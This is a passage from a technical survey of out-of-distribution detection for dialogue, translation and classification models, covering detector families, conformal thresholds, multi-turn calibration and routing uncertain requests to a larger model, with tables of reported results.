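A dialogue developer has some options that the image classifiers lacked. One is to compute distances using features from a separate network that was never trained on the booking task. *Trust The Typical* does this with three general text encoders, and cites research in which tuning a model for a task broke up the clear clusters formed in pretraining, leaving gaps where shifted inputs could go undetected. This doesn't fully answer Li and colleagues, who argue that what counts as typical is partly arbitrary. For example, the exact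 centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution is very atypical when judged by distance from the centre, but perfectly typical when judged by the average of its coordinates.

Another option is the likelihood ratio between a base model and its tuned version, which approximates p(x | OOD) / p_ID(x). Of the detectors discussed so far, this comes closest to what Li and colleagues ask for, but the spam test showed that it isn't always reliable.

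### Usefulness without identifying novelty

Li and colleagues judge a detector by whether it identifies inputs from another distribution. A booking service mostly needs to avoid bad replies, and a score that doesn't distinguish ambiguity from novelty can still help with that. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) studies selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is low, whatever the reason.

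The routing system by Zaera and colleagues shows how this can work in dialogue. It learns typical patterns from normal requests and scores a new request by how badly those patterns reconstruct its vector, so the score is close to a distance. They found that the intent classifier was also likely to misclassify supported requests with high scores. The system sends both these and unsupported requests to a large language model, so it doesn't need to tell them apart.

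A good OOD score doesn't necessarily predict failure well. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection were generally worse at predicting errors.

The translation experiments by Darrin and colleagues show that a detector can be relatively weak at recognizing out-of-distribution inputs and still improve average translation quality the most. They set each detector to remove about 20% of normal inputs and measured the quality of the remaining translations with BLEU, which counts overlaps with a human translation. Plain likelihood was one of the weakest detectors, with an AUROC of 0.78 for changes of language and 0.73 for changes of subject, but filtering with it raised the average BLEU by 7.2 points, more than with any other detector. The Rényi projection had AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86 but raised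 BLEU by only 2.8 points. Part of the difference may be because they had tuned the translation model further for the likelihood detector.

When the subject changed, the projection removed 63% of the shifted sentences, and the average BLEU of the rest fell by 5.9 points. The detector correctly identified many unusual sentences, but the model translated a lot of them well.

### Changes of style and changes of content

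In 2021, Arora and colleagues tested whether the kind of shift determines which score works. One detector used the confidence of RoBERTa, a classifier tuned on the normal data. The other used the input's perplexity under GPT-2, a small language model tuned on the same texts. Perplexity can roughly stand in for the reference-based family because, like the Mahalanobis distance, it measures how probable the input is among normal data, though it isn't reference-based itself, since it requires no stored examples.

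They expected the classifier to ignore background features such as style. If the semantic features φ_s and background features φ_b are independent given the label y, then

p(y | x) ∝ p(φ_b | y) · p(φ_s | y) · p(y) ∝ p(φ_s | y) · p(y).

The background term cancels because it is the same for every label. A change of style therefore shouldn't affect an ideal classifier's confidence, although it does affect the probability of the text. The AUROCs mostly fit this prediction.

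| Normal data | Shifted data | Main change | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | Other news topics | content | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four encyclopaedia categories | Ten other categories | content | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| Film reviews | Business reviews | style | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Average of 12 pairs | | style | 0.879 | 0.674 |

Perplexity did better on 11 of the 12 pairs with a change of style, and classifier confidence did better on both pairs with a change of content. Two pairs are weak evidence that classifier confidence is better for changes of content. The two detectors also use different networks, though of similar size, so the differences in performance may not be due to the scores alone.

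Both detectors performed poorly on most of the artificially altered examples. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196 on sentences with "and true is true" added five times, because language models assign high probability to repeated phrases. A phone transcript in which a caller repeats a phrase many times could look normal for the same reason.

The derivation doesn't fully apply to dialogue, because a model that writes free replies has no label that is independent of style. If a customer writes in slang, the model may well adjust its wording, so the entropy of its reply can change even when the request is ordinary. The claim that uncertainty doesn't detect changes of style is therefore much better supported for intent classifiers than for generators.

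### Three translation tests

Darrin and colleagues' translation experiments, published between 2022 and 2023, compare the families directly on models that generate text. When the input language changed, the Rényi divergence from uniform had an average AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for the Rényi projection. The whole difference comes from closely related languages.

| Model's language and shifted language | Divergence from uniform | Projection |
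|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Catalan | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Spanish, Portuguese | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dutch, Afrikaans | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Spanish, French | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German, French | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German, Dutch | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Coverage is a likely reason, because even normal sentences often lack a close match in this reference set, and the divergence from uniform doesn't need one. On changes of subject, where the language stays the same, the two scores were practically level, at 0.85 and 0.86. (The Mahalanobis distance is harder to place, because the summary gives it 0.92 on changes of language but the six detailed results average 0.81.)

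Uncertainty scores did much worse in the BLOOMZ test with German inputs. The five scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.71 for the Rényi projection. A model that handles dozens of languages is probably more confident in some than in others, so its confidence on German needn't stand out. Comparing replies with stored ones allows for several kinds of normal behaviour. Still, 0.71 is not a strong result, and BLOOMZ may have learned some German from stray passages in its training text.

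Likelihood also beat the Mahalanobis distance in the NLLB test with wrong language labels, scoring 0.80 to 0.62. It was useful there because it responds to something other than novelty. Nobody appears to have compared the two families on the equivalent mismatch in dialogue.

### Conditions for choosing a detector

The table combines these findings with the dialogue results from earlier sections. "Other text" includes translation, reviews and news.

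| Condition | What to expect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow model, tuned for one service | The best reference-based scores lead on average | measured on dialogue |
| General model with many normal uses | Uncertainty is close to chance and references help somewhat | measured on other text |
| Far shift, such as an unrelated language | Both families can work almost perfectly | measured on other text |
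| Near shift to a related language | Divergence from uniform leads | measured on other text |
| Near shift to an unsupported booking service | Both families are likely to miss many requests | inferred |
| Change of style | Input perplexity beats classifier confidence | measured on other text |
| Change of content, with a classifier | Classifier confidence beats input perplexity | measured on other text |
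| Change of content, with a model that writes replies | References help if the replies or hidden states change with the content | inferred |
| Familiar parts in an inconsistent combination | Likelihood leads | measured on other text |
| References cover most normal use | Distance to the closest reference works well, with little gain beyond about 1,200 examples | measured on dialogue |
| References omit a harmless group | Mahalanobis distance can flag nearly the whole group | measured on dialogue |
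| Access to full next-token probabilities only | Divergence from uniform and projection are both possible, and projection is usually better | measured on dialogue |
| Access to hidden states as well | Mahalanobis distance is about level with projection but fails on different corpora | measured on dialogue |
| Access to the text of replies only | Repeated sampling or distances from a separate text encoder are the main options | inferred |

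## Thresholds and responses during a conversation

A booking service needs a threshold to turn an anomaly score into an action, such as sending the reply, asking the customer a question or calling in a member of staff. The developer usually has to choose this threshold without knowing what out-of-distribution conversations will look like.

### Setting a threshold from normal data

To set the threshold, the developer can score a set of normal conversations kept apart from the reference set and choose the score that wrongly flags only an acceptable share of them. Darrin and colleagues did this in their translation tests, first keeping at least 80% of normal sentences and then 99%. The table shows the share of shifted sentences each detector removed.

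| Detector | New subject, 80% kept | New subject, 99% kept | New language, 80% kept | New language, 99% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi divergence from uniform | about 30% | 5.5% | 83.2% | 34.5% |
| Rényi projection | 63.1% | 26.5% | 57.0% | 10.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62.7% | 18.1% | 60.1% | 12.1% |
| Likelihood | 24.2% | 1.9% | 64.6% | 18.4% |

When the false-alarm rate was cut from about 20% to 1%, every detector caught fewer than half as many shifted inputs. Results also varied widely around the averages. With 80% of normal text kept, the projection removed 95% of the medical sentences given to the Spanish model but only 6% of the parliamentary sentences given to the German one. It removed 19% of normal sentences, so it was less likely to remove the German parliamentary text than normal text. A developer can use normal data to set the false-alarm rate, but not to predict how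 many shifted inputs the detector will catch.

With few normal conversations, even the false-alarm rate is uncertain. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach an error guarantee to almost any score, deals with this. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to email filters. For a new input x with score s(x) and n normal inputs with scores s_1 to s_n, they compute

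p(x) = (1 + number of s_i ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

and flag x if p(x) ≤ α. The chance of flagging a normal input is then at most α, provided that the new input and the stored ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. With 99 normal conversations and α = 5%, the detector flags an input if at most four of the 99 score as high or higher. A target of 1% needs at least 99 conversations, because p(x) can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1).

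The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With a 5% target, the false-alarm rate for a particular set will typically lie between 3% and 7% if the set has 99 independent conversations, and between 4.5% and 5.5% if it has 1,999.

Thresholds are also hard to set precisely when scores take only a few values. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, both now well out of date, for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude returned only 11 different values, so moving the threshold from one value to the next reclassified many emails at once. A threshold tuned in the usual way for a 1% false-alarm rate flagged 4% of legitimate emails. The conformal threshold flagged 0.8%, but it caught 87.5% of phishing and spam, compared with 93.8% for the usual threshold. For GPT-4o, the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. A developer who asks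 a chat model to rate how off-topic a message is could easily run into this problem, whereas divergences and distances take many more values.

Exchangeability is the weakest part of the argument, because customers change. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calibrated detectors on questions from bank customers and tested them on 500 paraphrases, written by a language model, that asked for the same supported services. A Mahalanobis detector rejected practically all of the paraphrases, although it rejected only about 5% of fresh normal examples in a control test on other data. A false-alarm guarantee therefore holds only for customers who write like those in the calibration set.

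### When shifted conversations are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of shifted inputs and also flags 52% of normal ones, the average rate for the Rényi projection on dialogue. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are shifted, it flags 95 of the 100 shifted inputs and 5,148 of the 9,900 normal ones. Only 95 of its 5,243 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct.

Accepting a lower catch rate helps only a little. On dialogue, the projection caught roughly 76% of shifted inputs while flagging 20% of normal ones. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are shifted, a detector with those rates raises 2,056 alarms, of which 76, or 3.7%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct at a 95% catch rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1%. Darrin and colleagues don't report how many shifted dialogues their detectors catch at such a low false-alarm rate. If the projection caught 26.5%, as it did for new subjects in translation,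 about a fifth of its alarms would be correct and it would miss nearly three quarters of the shifted inputs.

With a much better detector, most alarms can be correct even when the events are rare. When 2% of emails were phishing, Bista and colleagues' tuned BERT classifier with a conformal threshold raised 58 false alarms per 10,000 emails, and 78% of its alarms were correct. But that classifier was trained on thousands of labelled phishing and spam emails, and a detector for unknown dialogue shifts has no such examples to train on.

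A developer can limit the share of alarms that are false instead of the share of normal inputs flagged. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) describes existing methods that choose a threshold for each batch of inputs so that the expected share of false alarms stays below a target. These methods control only the average, so the alarms on a particular day can still be mostly false. With a detector as weak as those in the dialogue tests, such a method would often have to flag almost no inputs.

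### Checking every turn

Most services would check a conversation more than once. If each turn had a 5% chance of a false alarm and turns were independent, a normal 20-turn conversation would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of at least one false alarm.

Turns in a real conversation are correlated. A customer who writes in slang at the start will probably do so throughout, so false alarms tend to cluster in the same conversations. In the extreme case, 5% of customers set off the detector at every turn and the others never do. The false-alarm rate per turn is still 5%, but only 5% of conversations contain a false alarm. With ordinary clustering, the share of conversations with a false alarm should lie between 5% and 64%.

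Dividing the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of turns works even when the turns depend on one another. A rate of 0.25% per turn keeps the total for 20 turns at 5% or below, but it needs at least 399 calibration examples and makes the detector much less sensitive. Calibrating on whole conversations is probably better. The developer takes the highest score in each normal conversation and sets the threshold so that 5% of these maxima exceed it. This also works however the turns within a conversation depend on one another. The calibration conversations should be about as long as the real ones, since a longer conversation has more chances to produce a high score.

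SCOPE accumulates evidence across inputs in a running score, E, rather than reacting to a single alarm. E starts at 1. Each flagged input multiplies it by p₁/ε and each accepted input multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − ε), where ε is the permitted false-alarm rate and p₁ is a higher rate that the developer fixes beforehand. With ε = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.5, the factors are 10 and about 0.53. If the first two inputs are flagged, E rises to 100, while one flag followed by four accepted inputs leaves it below 1. If the service acts when E reaches 20, a normal stream has at most a 1 in 20 chance of triggering it, however long the stream is.

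That guarantee requires the chance of a false alarm to stay at or below ε regardless of what happened before. A customer who writes in slang breaks this condition, because one false alarm makes the next more likely. Li, Wang and colleagues tested shuffled streams of separate requests, not turns of one conversation, and they note that real traffic may behave differently.

The method may be more useful for monitoring a whole service. On unsupported banking requests that closely resembled supported ones, the Mahalanobis detector caught only 18% of individual requests, but the accumulated evidence crossed the threshold in 76% of streams. An operator could therefore learn that customers had begun asking for something new, even if the detector missed most of the individual requests.

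### The latest turn or the whole history

The score also depends on how much of the conversation the detector reads. "The second one, please" is an ordinary reply to a list of hotels but a strange one to a story about tomatoes. A detector that reads only the latest turn can't tell these two cases apart, so it will miss the dialogue breakdowns that Chen and Yu describe.

Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Intent Detection Considering Multi-Turn Dialogue Contexts*, point out that long histories can fill a detector's representation with material irrelevant to the current request. A plain average over the history can then hide a single odd turn. A score for the whole history may also stay high after the conversation has returned to normal, as when a customer chats for ten turns and then asks for a room. Because consecutive scores are computed from mostly the same text, false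 alarms cluster even more.

The detector Caro is designed to keep the relevant parts of the dialogue history. It summarises each dialogue twice, once with a plain average of the token vectors and once with learned weights, and training favours information that both summaries share. It also learns from probable out-of-scope examples that it finds in unlabelled conversations. On STAR, a set of service dialogues with 150 intents and about six earlier turns per example, Caro improved the F1 score for out-of-scope requests by over 29% compared with the best earlier method. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of out-of-scope requests caught. Some of the gain came from the unlabelled data, so it doesn't measure the value of history alone.

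A developer without such a model could compute one score for the latest turn and another for the history. Each score needs its own threshold, and the history score needs to be compared with scores from normal conversations cut off at a similar point.

The service's response to an alarm also affects later scores. If it asks "Would you like to book something?", the customer may send a puzzled reply unlike any message in the calibration data. A developer who lets the system ask such questions should include some of the resulting exchanges among the normal conversations.

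### Unusual inputs that the model handles well

Correctly flagging an unusual input can still lead to the wrong action. In Darrin and colleagues' tests, for example, the projection removed well-translated sentences on new subjects. The table gives BLEU translation scores for individual datasets before filtering and for the sentences that remained after it. Both filters were set to keep about 80% of normal text.

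| Shifted text | BLEU before | Projection: removed, BLEU of the rest | Divergence from uniform: removed, BLEU of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Spanish model | 59.4 | 95%, 44.5 | 20%, 64.1 |
| Medical, German model | 52.2 | 62%, 43.6 | 7%, 54.6 |
| Parliamentary, Spanish model | 33.2 | 89%, 34.2 | 54%, 41.8 |
| Catalan, Spanish model | 15.7 | 51%, 20.2 | 82%, 22.1 |

The Spanish model scored 59.6 on normal text and did about as well on medical sentences. The German model scored only 34.1 on normal text and did much better on medical sentences. Removing the medical sentences therefore didn't help. The model translated Catalan badly, however, and there the better detector was also the better filter.

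Darrin and colleagues say that reference-based detectors discard well-translated inputs more often, but maximum probability, which uses no references, also discarded them. It removed 86% of the Spanish model's medical sentences, and BLEU for the rest fell to 41.5. The Mahalanobis distance removed 96% of the same set and left BLEU almost unchanged at 59.7. The average quality of the remaining translations therefore doesn't show how many good ones a filter has removed, so a developer also needs to know the share removed.

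The dialogue tests include no equivalent measurement.

Ren and colleagues proposed selective generation, in which the system ranks its outputs by expected quality and withholds the worst. To estimate quality, they combined perplexity with the relative Mahalanobis distance in two ways. The first adds the percentile ranks of the two scores. An output at the 30th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance gets 125, so the system withholds it before one at the 60th and 20th percentiles, which gets 80. The second uses a linear regression to learn the weight of each score from outputs with known quality scores.

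The measure of success was Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders. The quality ranking for summaries came from human ratings of 100 examples from each of four datasets, and the one for translations came from BLEURT, an automatic measure.

| Score | Summaries, normal only | Summaries, all | Translations, normal only | Translations, all |
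|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Output distance | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Sum of ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.422 | 0.318 | 0.352 |

Ignoring ties, a rise from 0.300 to 0.422 means that the ranking puts about 71% of pairs in the right order instead of 65%. For translation, using input distance in the sum of ranks gave the best result, 0.361. On normal data alone, distance predicts quality poorly, and combining it with perplexity helps little or not at all. Distance helps when the data includes shifted inputs, for which perplexity is unreliable. For summaries of SAMSum chats, the correlation between perplexity and quality was only 0.068.

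The combined score gave the best average quality at almost every rate of withholding. It first withheld outputs for inputs far from the training data, such as chats and Reddit stories, and kept nearly all the BBC and CNN/DailyMail summaries until it had withheld about 30% of all outputs. In translation, legal texts were among the last it withheld. Ren and colleagues' detectors had failed to identify those texts as out-of-distribution, but the model translated them well, so releasing the translations was the right decision.

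For dialogue, a developer could have people rate a few hundred replies and fit the same kind of regression. The sum of ranks can be computed without ratings, but a developer would need some to check that it works.

### Passing doubtful requests to a larger model

A system can continue the conversation after flagging an input as possibly out of distribution. In the routing system by Zaera and colleagues, DistilBERT, a small classifier, first assigns each request to a supported intent. If the uncertainty score exceeds a threshold, a tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters receives the three most likely intents, each with a description, and either picks one or labels the request out of scope.

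The larger model learns to reject out-of-scope requests without real examples of them. The developers make two examples from each training request. The first offers options from the classifier, with the correct intent as the answer. The second offers three wrong intents, with "out of scope" as the answer. Five training requests per intent were enough to teach the model this.

They tested the system on HINT3, which contains real customer messages to a mattress shop, a fitness supplement seller and an online gaming company, with 21 to 57 intents per company. They also used BookData, 6,492 messages from their own commercial system with 42 intents. The table gives F1 scores for different routing thresholds.

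| Requests sent to the larger model | HINT3 average, tuned | BookData, tuned | BookData, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.831 |
| A moderate share | 0.752 | 0.857 | 0.826 |
| Many | 0.761 | 0.853 | 0.790 |
| All | 0.757 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

Sending every request to the larger model performed slightly worse than choosing which requests to send, and much worse when the model was untuned. The best earlier system averaged 0.752 on HINT3, and Mistral Large, a model with 123 billion parameters, averaged 0.738. Zaera and colleagues give model size and the amount of routing but not the time or money saved, so those savings are unknown.

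The first stage, DistilBERT, always chooses a supported intent, so the system can catch an out-of-scope request only if DistilBERT passes it on to the second stage. For the fitness shop, it passed on 70% to 96% of these requests, depending on the threshold. The gaming data were the hardest. When DistilBERT passed on many requests, the system caught 75% of out-of-scope messages but chose the right intent for only 56% of supported ones. The corresponding figures for an earlier two-step system were 95% and 41%.

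A second check can also reduce the share of false alarms when shifts are rare. In the example with 2,056 alarms, suppose the second model clears 95% of the normal inputs and confirms 90% of the shifted ones, regardless of the first stage's results. About 99 false alarms and 68 correct ones would remain, raising the share of correct alarms from 3.7% to 41%. Real second stages may do worse, because different models often misclassify the same inputs. When the tuned Llama model handled all of BookData, only 51% of its out-of-scope decisions were correct.

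Zaera and colleagues suggest that when a system classifies a request as out of scope, it should tell the user, hand the conversation to a person or alert the developers that the service needs a new function. Bista and colleagues match the strength of the response to the evidence. Their email filter clears inputs with p above 0.10, sends those between 0.01 and 0.10 to an analyst and those between 0.005 and 0.01 to a specialist, and blocks the rest, though staff can undo the block. A booking service could use similar steps, starting with a clarifying question, which takes an ordinary customer only a few seconds to answer.

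### Conformal prediction when the domain changes

Conformal methods can also return a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee requires the calibration questions and the new questions to be exchangeable, so it can fail under the kind of shift that a detector looks for. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, try to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones.

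The method turns old and new questions into vectors and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. A calibration question that resembles the new ones gets a large weight w_i. The threshold is a weighted percentile of the calibration scores and one added infinite score, whose weight λ provides a safety margin. By default, λ is the largest w_i.

Suppose there are ten calibration questions, two with weight 3 and eight with weight 0.5. The weights sum to 10 and λ is 3, so the infinite score has 3/13 of the total weight, or 23%. This exceeds the 10% that a 90% target allows, so the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. With equal weights, the infinite score would have only 1/11 of the total, and the threshold would be the highest calibration score. The method returns larger sets when few calibration questions are relevant to the new domain.

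With λ at least as large as every w_i, the probability that the set contains the right answer is at least

1 − α − Σ_i E[π_i · TV_i],

where π_i is the share of the total weight on question i. TV_i measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when question i's score swaps places with the new one. If the scores are exchangeable, the sum is zero when all weights are equal, and the usual guarantee returns. Otherwise the shortfall depends on TV_i, which the developer can't measure without correct answers from the new domain. Lin and colleagues show that it is small if questions with similar vectors have similar score distributions and the heavily weighted questions lie close to the new one. This also requires each score to depend only on its own question's vector, and the scores to be independent once the vectors are known.

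Researchers tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The goal was for the model's answer set to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. With the standard method, several models fell short in more than half of the pairs. The weighted method raised median coverage for every model and helped most where the standard method had fallen furthest short, but it produced modestly larger answer sets, and some pairs remained below 90%.

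This method is harder to use in a conversation. It needs a batch of unlabelled questions from the new domain, so it can't respond to the first message from that domain. Open-ended replies also have no fixed list of options. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) points out that a set built from sampled answers can't contain the right one if the model never sampled it. If none of the samples is right in 15% of conversations, coverage can't exceed 85%, whatever the threshold.

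The weighting could even make a shift detector miss more of the inputs it should catch. If a booking service recalibrated its alarm threshold to match all recent traffic, and that traffic included many calls about gardening, the normal conversations most like those calls would gain weight. These conversations probably have high anomaly scores, so the threshold would rise and the detector would let more gardening calls through. Before reweighting, someone has to decide which new conversations the service should accept.
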